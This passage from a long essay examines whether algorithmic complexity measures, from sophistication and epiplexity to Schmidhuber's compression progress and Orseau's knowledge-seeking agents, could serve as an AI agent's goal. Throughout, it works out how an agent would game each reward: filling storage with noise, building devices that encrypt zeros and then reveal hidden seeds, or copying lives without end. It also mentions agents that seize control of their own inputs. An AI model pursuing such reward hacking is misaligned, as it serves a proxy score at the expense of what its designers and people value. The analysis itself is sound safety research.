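For a string of zeros, the model can be a set with one member, which takes about 133 bits to describe on the earlier assumptions. For noise, it can be the set of all n-bit strings, which takes about the same number of bits. For noise plus filler, the model is the set of all strings with k arbitrary bits followed by n − k zeros, which can be described with only n and k. The drive full of hashes also has low sophistication, because its K is small and a string's sophistication can't exceed its K by more than a constant.

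Highly sophisticated strings nevertheless exist. Aaronson and colleagues credit the proof to Gács, Tromp and Vitányi and to Antunes and Fortnow, who showed that some n-bit strings have a sophistication of at least n − c minus a multiple of log n. A counting argument shows why:

- Choose a number m slightly below n, and consider every set that a program of up to m bits can list. Keep those for which the program's length plus log₂|S| is less than n.
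- These sets are too few and too small to contain all 2^n strings between them. Let x be the first string that none of them contains.
- A program can find x if it knows how many programs of up to m bits halt, because it can run them until that many have stopped. So K(x) is at most m plus a few multiples of log n.
- Any model of x with K(S) ≤ m gives a two-part description of at least n bits. If m is far enough below n, this exceeds K(x) + c, so no such model qualifies. The sophistication of x is therefore above m.

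On the one-gigabyte drive, m can be within a few hundred bits of eight billion. The most sophisticated contents are therefore almost incompressible, and any compressor would treat them as noise. They differ from noise in that an extremely long computation connects them to the halting problem.

No agent could build this string on demand. Aaronson and colleagues argue that a short program that uses coin tosses will almost certainly print something of low sophistication. The model can be the set of all outputs about as probable as the actual one, and describing that set takes only the program and about log n more bits.

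Their argument implies that if the laws of nature and the starting state of the universe have a short description and everything else is chance, the sophistication of any drive is almost certainly no more than several thousand bits, whether it holds the encyclopedia or noise. Nearly all the options of an agent rewarded for sophistication would therefore score close to zero on a scale that runs to eight billion bits.

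Nobody could confirm a high sophistication score either, because Chaitin's limit on proofs of high K also applies to sophistication, which is at most K plus a constant. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

Sophistication is also brittle. A slight increase in c can lower it from nearly n to a constant, because a much simpler model then qualifies. Coarse sophistication avoids this by adding c to the score and taking the minimum over all c. This also halves the range, because the set of all n-bit strings gives a score of about n − K(x) and the set containing only x gives about K(x), so the minimum is never much above n/2.

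Antunes and Fortnow proved that coarse sophistication agrees, to within a multiple of log n, with a version of logical depth that measures running time on the Busy Beaver scale. On this scale, a running time counts as k bits if it is about the longest that any halting k-bit program can run. Even 10⁷⁷ steps count as only a few dozen bits, so five weeks of hashing adds very little depth.

### Which regularities count

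Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a closely related measure, effective complexity, in 1996. They treat an object as a typical member of an ensemble, which is a set of possible objects with a probability for each. The object's effective complexity is the length of a concise description of the ensemble, and thus of the object's regularities. A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses both have low effective complexity.

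In 2003 the philosopher James McAllister objected that an object doesn't determine its ensemble. A temperature record from one weather station contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle, passing storms and perhaps a slow warming. Someone studying storms will treat them as signal, while someone studying climate will discard them as noise, so the two will get different effective complexities from the same record. McAllister concluded that the value depends on investigators' interests. He argued that for a string with no physical meaning, the value is close to zero, equal to K or arbitrary, depending on the rule for choosing the regular part.

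Sophistication does supply a rule, which is to take the smallest model that gives a near-shortest description. But under that rule, everything in a universe with simple laws scores close to zero, so it supports McAllister's point more than it answers it. A designer who wants books to score higher has to list the regularities that count, and an agent can then satisfy the list with random choices. If word frequencies count, for example, the agent can make an elaborate table of frequencies by tossing coins and write nonsense that matches it.

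### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues wanted to measure the visible complexity that, in some systems, rises and then falls as entropy increases. Cream poured on coffee starts as a simple layer, forms tendrils and ends as a uniform mixture. The universe seems to follow the same course, from a smooth early plasma through galaxies and planets to a thin, uniform gas. The researchers knew of no efficient way to approximate sophistication or logical depth, even in versions that limit computing resources, so they settled on what they call apparent complexity, the Kolmogorov complexity of a blurred picture of the object.

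The simulated cup is a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at each tick the program swaps one random pair of neighbouring cream and coffee particles. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle takes a random step at each tick, and any number of them can share a cell.

To blur the picture, the program replaced each cell by the average of a small square around it and sorted the averages into three classes: mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed. The file size of the result under gzip was the estimate of complexity, and the size of the compressed original was the estimate of entropy. (An earlier attempt to estimate sophistication directly, with an algorithm that splits data into a codebook and a message, gave only noisy results.)

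In both versions, entropy rose, while complexity rose and then fell. Other compression programs gave similar curves. In grids of different sizes, maximum entropy grew with the area of the grid, while maximum complexity grew only with its width. The time to reach maximum complexity grew with the area.

But part of the complexity came from the sorting. Where cream shades smoothly into coffee, some row of averages lies on the border between two classes, and tiny fluctuations push its cells to one side or the other. This gives the blurred picture a ragged line that gzip has to record. To reduce this, Aaronson and colleagues used seven classes and let each cell move up or down by one class wherever that made the file smaller. They also proved that apparent complexity never becomes large when the particles don't interact, so the hump in the non-interacting version can't have been evidence of real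 structure. For interacting particles, they have numerical evidence of a genuine peak and leave the proof as an open problem.

Apparent complexity seems a reasonable way to describe a cup that nobody is trying to optimise. An agent that could place the particles would maximise it with noise coarse enough to survive the blur, rather than with tendrils. It would divide the grid into blocks as wide as the blur and choose at random whether each block is coffee, cream or mixed. In a grid 100 cells wide with a blur of five cells, that gives 400 independent blocks and about 634 bits of apparent complexity. This total grows with the area of the grid, while the natural peak grows only with the width, so in a large cup the total far exceeds the natural peak.

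Aaronson and colleagues also discuss light-cone complexity, a measure by Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger. For a point in space and time, it is the amount of information that the point's past (everything that could influence it) carries about its future (everything it can influence). Noise that is fresh at every moment scores zero. But a fully mixed cup that changes one particle at a time keeps a high score, because its past and future share almost all their random detail. An agent could therefore get a high score by writing noise once and then barely changing it.

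### Structure for an observer with limited time

Sophistication fails as a goal largely because it ignores running time. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that takes running time into account. They began from puzzles in machine learning. The program AlphaZero, for instance, learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and a training algorithm. Both have short descriptions, so the large trained network contains almost no information as measured by K. But an observer with limited computing time can't derive the strategies from the rules, so the strategies are something for that observer to learn.

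Let X be a random source of data, and consider only probability models P that run within a time limit T. Among them, take the model P* that minimises

|P| + the expected value of log₂(1/P(X)),

the length of the model plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, short for "epistemic complexity". The second term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer.

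For fair coin tosses, the best model is a short program that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is at most a small constant. A source that prints either 0101… or 1010… also has at most constant epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, cryptographically secure pseudorandom generators have an epiplexity barely above a constant and an entropy close to the maximum. So the hash-like output that an agent rewarded for depth would produce has little epiplexity for an observer too slow to redo the computation.

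It's less clear what scores high. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as log n. They call this a very modest amount of structure, and the proof doesn't produce an example. The score also depends on T, so the designer's choice of T determines what counts as structure. For example, an observer that can simulate the Game of Life directly needs only its rules, while a slower one has to learn how the moving shapes behave.

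Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the network's prediction error at each stage of training exceeds its final error. They admit that the argument that this separates structure from noise is heuristic. Their other method is more rigorous but harder to carry out, and the two usually rank datasets similarly. They report that the estimates help explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more widely than training on images. They caution that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

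An agent rewarded for the simpler estimate could fill the drive with flashcards. Each card has a number on one side and 1,000 coin tosses on the other, and each appears ten times in scrambled order. The drive has room for about 780,000 different cards. A network that memorises them predicts badly at first and well later, so the drive's estimated structure is at least 780 million bits.

Under the exact definition, the epiplexity depends on which of two models gives a total length a few bits shorter. The first model contains all the answers. The second encodes each answer as noise on its first appearance and looks it up afterwards. The epiplexity is about 780 million bits if the first model gives the shorter total and perhaps a few thousand if the second does.

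## Does rewarding learning avoid both outcomes?

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed rewarding an agent for discovering order in its data, regardless of how ordered the data end up. Noise has no order to discover, and a drive full of zeros has none left after the first few bits, so neither earns the agent much reward. But data that look like noise and then turn out to follow a trivial rule earn it a large reward, and the agent can produce as much of this data as it likes.

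### Beauty and interestingness

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) distinguishes beauty from interestingness. Data are beautiful to an observer if the observer's present compressor can encode them in few bits. They are interesting if that number is falling because the compressor is improving. A song that someone has heard ten times in a row may be beautiful in this sense, but it is no longer interesting. A song in an unfamiliar style is neither, at least until the listener starts to pick up its rules.

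Interestingness is therefore the rate at which beauty increases, and the agent's reward at each step is the number of bits that its latest learning has saved:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h).

Here h is everything the agent has observed up to step t+1, p(t) is its compressor before the latest learning, and p(t+1) is its compressor afterwards. C is the number of bits needed to encode h, including the bits that describe the compressor. Both compressors have to encode the same history, so the agent gets no reward just for receiving new data.

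If we add up these rewards over the agent's life, most of the terms cancel. Apart from a constant for the compressor it started with,

total reward = (bits that each observation costs on arrival) − (bits that the whole history costs at the end).

Suppose a compressor reads a blank one-gigabyte drive using Laplace's rule of succession, which gives another zero a probability of (k+1)/(k+2) after k zeros in a row. It encodes the eight billion zeros in 33 bits as they arrive, so reading them earns a reward of at most 33 bits, compared with eight billion under the compression utility. Coin tosses take eight billion bits to encode both on arrival and at the end, so they earn nothing. Half a drive of noise followed by half a drive of zeros, on which the formulas that combine complexity and size failed, also earns almost nothing.

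Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, describes the same two extremes for an agent with a camera. Its input is perfectly predictable if it always stays in the dark and incompressible if it sits in front of a screen of white noise. It can't improve its compressor in either place, so it has a reason to leave.

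*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives an example with red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds a generator of white noise. If every box shows a 10,000-bit picture, and a red picture takes 100 bits once the agent has learned its pattern, then opening a red box gives a reward of 9,900 bits. Opening it again gives almost nothing, because the compressor already knows the picture. A blue box never gives any reward. The agent soon learns to open unopened red boxes, which shows that it can predict where it will learn something even in places it has never visited.

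In this example, someone else has filled the boxes. The agent's reward for a box is highest when the picture takes as many bits as possible to encode on arrival and as few as possible afterwards, and an agent that fills its own boxes can arrange both.

### Learning the seed afterwards

An agent rewarded for compression progress can earn that reward from a pseudorandom stream. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) attributes this example to Steve Rayhawk in 2009. A pseudorandom generator expands a seed of n random bits into a stream of 2^n bits. The agent can look up the seed, but until it does, its limited computing power prevents it from telling the stream from noise, so it has to store all 2^n bits. After looking up the seed, it replaces the stored stream with the seed and the generator's code, which together take only about n bits plus a constant.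 The progress can be made arbitrarily large, and Looks remarks that most people would find it very uninteresting.

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber said that an AI could have no better or more moral goal than to keep improving how well it compresses what it senses, and gave science and art as examples of what this would encourage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, says he raised a similar objection with Schmidhuber there. He suggested that the AI would instead build devices that choose random cryptographic keys, encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros, and then reveal the keys.

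The two objections are closely related. A stream cipher encrypts a message by expanding a short key into a pseudorandom stream and flipping the message's bits wherever the stream has a one. If the message is all zeros, the encrypted text is the pseudorandom stream, so Yudkowsky's device is the same as Rayhawk's generator. The key has to be much shorter than the message, because learning the key to a one-time pad, which is as long as the message, would save no bits.

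Suppose the device fills the one-gigabyte drive from a 256-bit seed. When the agent first reads the drive, it needs eight billion bits to encode the contents. Once it learns the seed, it needs only 256 bits plus a few thousand for the generator, so its reward is almost eight billion bits. No other contents could give a noticeably larger reward, because a sensible compressor never uses much more than one bit to encode each bit it reads.

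The agent earns less from the encyclopedia. If it reads the encyclopedia with a compressor as good as gzip and later improves that compressor to match the best known program, it earns about 1.87 billion bits. It can earn this reward only once, whereas the device can use a new seed every time. The digits of pi would also give a reward once, to an agent that took them for noise and then recognised them.

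The agent can earn practically the same reward even if being told a seed doesn't count as a discovery. The device could set all but 40 bits of each seed to zero and leave the agent to find those 40. That takes at most 1.1 trillion attempts, or about 18 minutes at a billion a second.

The reward wouldn't shrink with repetition either. After a few rounds the agent knows exactly how the device works, but it can't compress the next stream until it has the next seed.

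The reward also depends on the order of events. If the agent learns the seed first, it can predict the whole stream, so the stream takes almost no extra bits to encode and brings almost no reward. The agent ends up with the same data and knowledge, but without the eight billion bits of reward. An agent that can choose when to learn something therefore has a reason to wait until it has collected plenty of data that the new knowledge would compress.

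### How much computing the agent can do

Looks shows that the size of the reward depends on how C treats running time and on which compressors the agent can find. He distinguishes three cases. The table shows each case for the one-gigabyte drive with its 256-bit seed, leaving out the generator's code and other small constants.

| How the agent counts cost | Bits before it learns the seed | Bits after | Reward |
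|---|---|---|---|
| Program length, with unlimited computing | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Program length plus the logarithm of running time, with unlimited computing | 520 | 289 | 231 |
| Program length, with realistic computing | 8 billion | 256 | almost 8 billion |

If computing time doesn't count, the agent can compress the stream without knowing the seed. It can store roughly the first 256 bits and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. This description is about as short as one that contains the seed, so learning the seed gives almost no further compression.

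The Kolmogorov complexity K of any fixed history is a fixed number, so an agent can make compression progress only while its description of that history is longer than K. An agent that already had the shortest program could make no progress.

In the second case, each doubling of the running time adds a penalty of one bit, as in Schmidhuber's speed prior, which gives less weight to data that take longer to compute. Schmidhuber offers the same trade-off as an alternative way to measure a compressor's performance. For Rayhawk's stream of 2^n bits, trying all the seeds takes about n × 2^n steps, a penalty of n + log₂ n bits. An agent that knows the seed still needs 2^n steps to print the stream, a penalty of n bits. The difference is log₂ n bits, so Looks concludes that the agent gains at most a logarithmic amount by learning the seed.

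That conclusion depends on the enormous length of the stream. Printing the contents of the drive takes eight billion steps, or 33 bits, while searching for a 256-bit seed adds 264 bits. The gain is 231 bits, which is far more than log₂ 256 = 8 but still a tiny fraction of eight billion.

A real agent is in the third case. At a billion billion attempts a second, trying 2^256 seeds would take more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe. The agent has to treat the stream as noise until it learns the seed, at which point it earns the full reward. Looks points out that the principle of compression progress was intended for such limited agents.

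### Weighting the data

Looks suggests weighting the reward by the importance of the data, so that progress on the knowledge in books or on images of human faces is rewarded but progress on the output of a pseudorandom generator is not. He calls this somewhat less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical.

The weights, rather than the formula, then mostly determine which data are worth learning. They also have to account for data that fit a highly weighted description but have the same flaw. If pictures of faces have a high weight, the agent can have a device draw millions of faces, using a hidden seed to choose every hair and freckle. Each picture is a face, but nearly all the agent's progress comes from learning the seed.

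A language model can supply the weights instead of a person writing them by hand. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) discuss OMNI, a framework that uses language models to judge what people would find worthwhile and new. They accept that it works in practice but doubt how far it will generalise, because what teaches a person something may teach an artificial learner nothing. That objection is sound if the aim is to make a machine learn quickly. A designer who wants the machine to care about what people care about might see the reliance on human interests as an advantage.

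Schmidhuber also allows for an external reward, for example by adding it to the reward for compression progress. A robot might lose points for hitting a wall and gain them for reaching a place its teacher has chosen. He defends curiosity mainly as a built-in drive that helps a limited learner when external rewards are rare, and he says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity is harmful. The hidden seed is a much weaker objection to that proposal than to the one Yudkowsky reports. A robot in an ordinary building is unlikely to come across a device that encrypts zeros, and the external reward can outweigh curiosity if the designer scales the two properly. An agent that can build anything and has no other goal could build such a device, and no other reward would outweigh its curiosity.

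### Surprise and information

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned a reward in proportion to their prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. Follow-up work in 1991 pointed out that such an agent would concentrate on anything its predictor kept getting wrong, whether because of noise or because the predictor was too weak. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this the "Noisy TV" problem, since the agent would sit in front of a television showing static. The 1991 agents had a second network that learned to predict how much the predictor would change. This network could learn that static changed the predictor little in the long run, even though it produced wildly varying errors.

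Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, prediction error depends on the predictor. A predictor that doesn't recognise pi makes as many errors on the binary digits of pi as on coin tosses. An agent that seeks out prediction errors may therefore settle for pseudorandom data, like the agent rewarded for the size of a gzip archive.

Research on knowledge-seeking agents precisely distinguishes surprise from learning. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, without a teacher or external reward. A later version, the entropy-seeking agent, combines weighted hypotheses about its environment into a single prediction ξ. Its reward for an observation is −log₂ ξ, which is large if the observation was improbable.

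In a deterministic world, where each hypothesis predicts exactly one observation at each step, this reward equals the information gained. If the hypotheses that predicted what the agent observed had a total weight of 1/8, the observation rules out the hypotheses holding the other 7/8, and the agent gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

In a world with chance events, part of the surprise is noise:

expected surprise = expected information gain + expected noise,

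where the noise is the surprise that would remain if the agent already knew which hypothesis was true. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair brings one bit of surprise and no information. Turning over a card that is equally likely to be red or black brings one bit of each. Tossing a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed brings 0.81 bits of surprise, of which 0.5 are noise and 0.31 are information about the coin. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, noise therefore distracts the entropy-seeking agent from finding out which hypothesis is true.

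Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by rewarding only the information. If an observation changes the weight of hypothesis i from wᵢ to wᵢ′, the gain is

Σ wᵢ′ log₂(wᵢ′/wᵢ).

This quantity is zero if the weights don't change, no matter how improbable the observation was. Orseau and colleagues show that the resulting agent does not count noise as information and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

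*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a version of the noisy television. The agents moved around a grid of tiles, and a tile next to their starting position produced uniformly random signals. There were enough possible signals that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring. For example, if a tile shows one of 1,024 equally likely symbols, each observation carries ten bits of surprise, while finding out which of four equally likely kinds an unexplored tile is carries only two. Two agents that sought improbable observations watched the noise indefinitely. The agent rewarded for information gain ignored it and explored the grid. Because the grid was built to trap the first two agents, the result illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

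The information-seeking agent also has a good defence against the hidden seed. With unlimited computing power, it could identify a 256-bit seed from roughly the first 256 bits of the stream and predict the rest, so it would gain 256 bits of information from the drive instead of eight billion.

The agent's total reward is also limited. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives each possible environment ν a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)). If the agent becomes certain that ν is the true environment, it has gained K(ν) bits of information relative to its starting weights. It therefore gets more reward for learning a more complex environment, but it can't make ν more complex, because ν already describes how the world would respond to anything the agent might do.

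Much of what there is to learn may be old noise. A sealed book might contain a billion coin tosses recorded last year. An agent with a separate hypothesis for every possible text would gain a billion bits of information by reading it, while an agent with the single hypothesis that the pages are random would gain none. Both descriptions of the book give the same predictions, so no observation can settle which is right. The agent with separate hypotheses would rather read the coin tosses than a history book of the same length, because the history book is partly predictable.

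In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked by manipulation. He and Mark Ring had shown that some reward-seeking agents would take control of their own inputs, while a knowledge-seeking agent would not. That is an advantage, but neither the book nor the seed involves fakery, since the agent doesn't know the coin tosses until it reads them.

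Nobody can build the ideal version of either agent. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a finite lifetime, an algorithm can approach a nearly optimal policy for both, but it doesn't indicate when it has reached one. A practical approximation has limited computing power, so it may treat a pseudorandom stream as eight billion bits of unknown information.

### When progress predicts more progress

Compression progress measures past learning, but an agent has to choose what to study beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber investigate whether past progress on a string x predicts future progress. They consider the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. As r grows, this length falls from about |x| towards K(x), and each drop is a discovery that required more computing.

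Their main result is that the chance of a further drop depends on how recent the last one was. If the last drop came at effort m and the agent has reached effort t without another, the probability of any further drop is roughly

2^(−(t−m)).

The number and size of the earlier drops hardly matter, although many practical systems choose tasks by how large the latest progress was.

This result applies to strings drawn at random from a prior, and the choice of prior matters. Suppose the best description so far is 1,000 bits longer than t. A further drop in its length is about 1,000 times as likely under Solomonoff's prior, which favours strings with short programs, as under the prior that favours short strings. The drop also saves about 500 bits on average instead of two. Under the speed prior, the chance of a further drop is close to zero, because a string that needs a very long computation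 has almost no weight.

The theorem measures effort on the Busy Beaver scale, where a few dozen bits represent more steps than any physical computer could take. It also holds only up to a factor that can be as large as a power of the string's length. For the one-gigabyte drive, this factor could cancel 33 bits of stagnation, or a multiple of 33, so the formula has no direct use for a real machine.

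Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran experiments on three simple systems that are, in principle, universal computers. They enumerated about 120 million programs for 2-tag systems, which rewrite strings of letters, 34 million for the cellular automaton Rule 110 and 2.3 billion for the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. When several programs printed the same string, the researchers could track how its shortest known description shrank as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the longer a string had gone without progress, the less progress remained on average. The results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than the theory, most clearly for Rule 110. The programs were very short (at most 11 instructions in Brainfuck), so the experiments support the general trend more than any particular rate.

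The whole history of progress probably matters more for living things, the weather or the Mandelbrot set, where each discovery tends to reveal more puzzles. None of the three priors favours such objects, and it is not known what kind of prior would.

Judging data by recent progress would help an agent abandon a cipher whose key it never finds. It wouldn't help with Rayhawk's generator, because each new seed brings another breakthrough, so the last one is always recent. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a new object most interesting when it makes data the agent already holds much easier to describe. A 256-bit seed does this when it reduces a gigabyte of apparent noise to a few thousand bits.

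## Do these results refute the view that complexity is valuable?

People who call complexity valuable usually do so without a formula. In the comments on *My main problem with utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post from 2011 or earlier, one reader wanted society's utility function to include a term for the complexity of the universe, society, the environment and our minds. The reader called this an absolute, objective value and thought it might be sufficient alone. Another replied that maximising any formal definition of complexity would tile the universe with "random noise, fractals, or some other extremely uninteresting system". When a further comment asked the advocates whether they wanted this, one answered that living systems do produce high-entropy states and bring heat death closer, but asked why that mattered.

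The word "any" is too strong, since a long enough formula could describe a civilisation in detail and give it the top score. The reply is nearly right for short formulas. If short programs can list the outcomes and calculate their scores, Dingle's argument about optima shows that some top-scoring outcome has a short description. An outcome with a short description can still look intricate, as fractals do. If no program can calculate the score, as with K, the top-scoring outcome can be noise.

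An outcome with a short description can still be interesting. If our universe were deterministic, with simple laws and a simple starting state, everything in it, including poets, would have low Kolmogorov complexity.

### A bad measure of a real value

People ordinarily call both static and a steady tone simple, and call only certain patterns in between complex. So perhaps Kolmogorov complexity is a poor formalisation of a sound intuition, and the fact that noise maximises it counts only against the formalisation.

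The intuition that complexity is valuable explains some common judgements. Many people think happiness from music or friendship is worth more than the same happiness from a brain electrode, perhaps partly because the electrode is so simple. Delahaye and Vidal, in *Universal ethics*, object that most ethical systems value human happiness above all else. They want a theory that can also explain why a symphony has value in itself, and complexity is an obvious candidate for that explanation.

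Encryption shows how much this intuition differs from K. If we encrypt the Wikipedia file with a 256-bit key, the result looks like coin tosses. Anyone who learns what it is will consider it more complex than static, because it contains an encyclopedia. But its K is at most about 0.89 billion bits, going by the Hutter Prize record, while the static has a K of eight billion.

A better measure would have to reverse that order without rewarding something equally pointless. Logical depth and sophistication fail to do this, but their failure doesn't prove that no measure could. Someone can reasonably hold that complexity is valuable and that nobody has yet defined it, though a designer can't program that position into an agent.

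It is also possible that people value particular things that happen to be complex. We are glad if a friend is happy because of a painting, but we would be puzzled if the cause were that the numbers of red and black cars on the way to work had a prime greatest common divisor. A defender of complexity can answer that a computer finds a greatest common divisor easily, while making sense of a painting takes an enormous amount of machinery. But we can replace the divisor with an arbitrary rule whose description is as long as that of the machinery, and happiness triggered by the rule would seem no better.

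On this view, complexity is related to value much as consistency is related to truth. True beliefs are always consistent, but making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true, and may mean changing a true belief to fit a false one. Similarly, if people want many different things, a world that satisfies them will be complex, but making a world complex might not satisfy anyone. One commenter in the utilitarianism thread thought that the love of complexity was a side effect of this kind and would disappear if everything else were solved.

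### One value among several

Few of these objections apply to someone who values complexity alongside happiness, freedom and other values, which is a much safer position than making it the only goal. *Fake Utility Functions* describes people who choose something like "complexity" as the one simple goal for a superintelligence and don't look for serious objections. It points out that a machine could give us everything we want except control over our own lives.

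Suppose the agent's utility is V + wK, where V covers all the other values and w is the weight of one bit. Warming a litre of air by one degree adds more than 10²⁰ bits, over 100 billion times as much as the information in the encyclopedia. If w is large enough for the encyclopedia's complexity to affect any decision, heat will outweigh every other value. Capping wK doesn't help, because a room full of air would already reach any cap low enough for books to make a difference.

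The designer could apply the complexity term only to the one-gigabyte drive. If V requires the agent to keep the encyclopedia in some recoverable form, the agent will compress it to about 111 megabytes and fill the other 889 with random bits. V preserves the encyclopedia, and the complexity term adds only the noise. If the drive is no better than it would be with those 889 megabytes blank, K is not even a minor value.

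One commenter in the thread avoids this difficulty by valuing certain complex things, sometimes more when they are more complex, without valuing complexity itself. On this view, complexity multiplies the value of things that already matter. The multiplier can't be Kolmogorov complexity, though, because adding static to a symphony would then improve it.

The case for valuing complexity is perhaps most persuasive when it concerns diversity. One human may be worth more than one spotted owl, but it is less obvious that the ten-billionth human is worth more than the last spotted owl. The usual explanation is that humans resemble one another, so another human adds less that is new.

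K does not support that explanation. If the connections in one brain take 10¹⁸ bits to record, as assumed earlier, nearly all of the ten-billionth person's record would be new, because the information people share is tiny by comparison (a genome holds only about six billion bits). The death of the last owl would lose a genome of two or three billion bits and the record of a much smaller brain. An agent with the complexity utility would therefore save the human. That may be the right choice, but the agent would make it because most of a brain's wiring is hard to compress.

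### Complexity as a limit

Complexity might also limit how much other goods can count. The proposal came out of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In the original version, *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers:

- 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987.
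- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger again, beyond any comparison.

The threat is almost certainly a bluff, but a short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3 (Tromp's 49-bit program prints a larger number). Solomonoff's prior therefore gives the threat a probability that is tiny but still far greater than 1/3↑↑↑↑3. An agent that values lives in proportion to their number has to pay.

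komponisto (2010), in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, suggested that utility should grow only with the complexity of the scenario. This generalises a proposal by Michael Vassar that any number of identical lives should count as one. If we measure utility in units of one per bit, a scenario worth 1,000 units must have a K of at least about 1,000 bits. Its prior probability is then around 2^(−1,000), so it contributes only about 10⁻²⁹⁸ to the expected utility. A commenter welcomed the idea on other grounds too, since it seemed "gauche" for simple pleasures or paperclips to be worth unlimited amounts.

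Wei Dai, another contributor, objected that a program could search all possible scenarios for one to which the agent's brain assigned a utility of −3↑↑↑↑3. That scenario's K would be no greater than that of the brain and the number together. komponisto answered that the search works only if the brain can calculate its own utilities, which is impossible if they follow K. Wei Dai accepted this and tried another example.

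Suppose that a simulation contains 3↑↑↑↑3 identical copies of a utopian planet and as many copies of a pretty good one. Pressing a button turns X of the utopian planets into copies of the pretty good one, where X is a random number of 10¹⁰⁰ digits. A program that describes the result must encode X, so K rises by about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits. This is far more than an atom-by-atom description of both planets would take.

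An agent with the complexity utility would therefore press the button, although all it does is make planets worse. An agent with the compression utility would try to stop anyone pressing it, but only because X is random. If the button downgraded every utopian planet, that agent would want it pressed, because a program would then have only one kind of planet to describe.

Komponisto replied that complexity sets an upper limit on utility, but utility need not rise when complexity does. On this view, more downgrades are always worse, so the agent leaves the button alone. This answers the example and shows that K can have a role in a utility function without rewarding noise.

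If an agent can calculate its utilities, however, limiting each world's utility to its complexity K puts a fixed ceiling on utility. Suppose a one-megabyte program calculates the utility. For any score N that some world reaches, a slightly longer program can search for the first world that scores at least N and print it. That world's K is therefore at most about eight million bits plus 2 log₂ N. Since its utility can't exceed its K, no world can score much above eight million, however good it is.

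The ceiling does not apply to a utility that no program can calculate, but such a utility may have an infinite expectation. The limit makes each threat negligible, but not necessarily the sum of all threats. K has an infinite expectation under Solomonoff's weights, as the discussion of de Blanc's result showed, and so would a utility that always stayed close to its limit.

Anyone who thinks that adding good lives never makes a world worse faces a further difficulty. Describing one particular person takes about 10¹⁸ bits, but describing a world that contains every possible person takes far fewer, because a short loop can run through all the brain records. Suppose one gigabyte of code can simulate a person from each record and leave out the bad lives. The world with everyone in it then has a utility of at most eight billion, and a world with only some of those people can't be worth more. So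 the limit on a single person's value falls from 10¹⁸ to eight billion.

A complexity limit also doesn't improve a bad goal. A machine that values paperclips could still make them forever if its utility grew slowly enough. komponisto accepted this and proposed the limit as a necessary condition for a safe utility function, not a sufficient one.

### Duplicate lives

Vassar's idea that identical lives should count only once fits K well, because a second copy of a life, like a second copy of the encyclopedia, adds only a small constant to K. An agent with the complexity utility is therefore indifferent to copies. But each copy adds its full length to |x| − K(x), so an agent with the compression utility would make copies endlessly.

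Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* tests intuitions about this with a thought experiment. We learn that we live in one of 100 identical simulations, which will stay identical until the universe ends. The organisation running them is short of money, and can either shut down 99 of them (option A) or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all (option B). Wei Dai prefers A, and guesses that most people would too.

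In the table, L is the length of one simulation's record and K is its complexity. The table omits small constants, and losing everything scores zero.

| Utility | Option A | Option B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of simulations | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Complexity utility | K | 0.01K | A |
| Compression utility | L − K | L − 0.01K | B |

The complexity utility is consistent with Wei Dai's view. The compression agent accepts a gamble with a 99 per cent risk of destroying everyone, and its preference for that gamble is stronger the more information our world contains.

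A comment on the post describes nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, of whom only two can survive. The commenter would save Alice and one Bob, and infers that there must be "some terminal value for complexity". If each person's record is an incompressible 10¹⁸ bits, Alice and one Bob have a combined K of 2 × 10¹⁸, and two Bobs have half that. The complexity agent therefore saves Alice. The compression agent saves two Bobs instead, because they score 10¹⁸ while Alice and one Bob score zero. But the complexity agent would score just as well with a random record of the same length in Alice's place, so its choice is weak evidence that it values what the commenter values.

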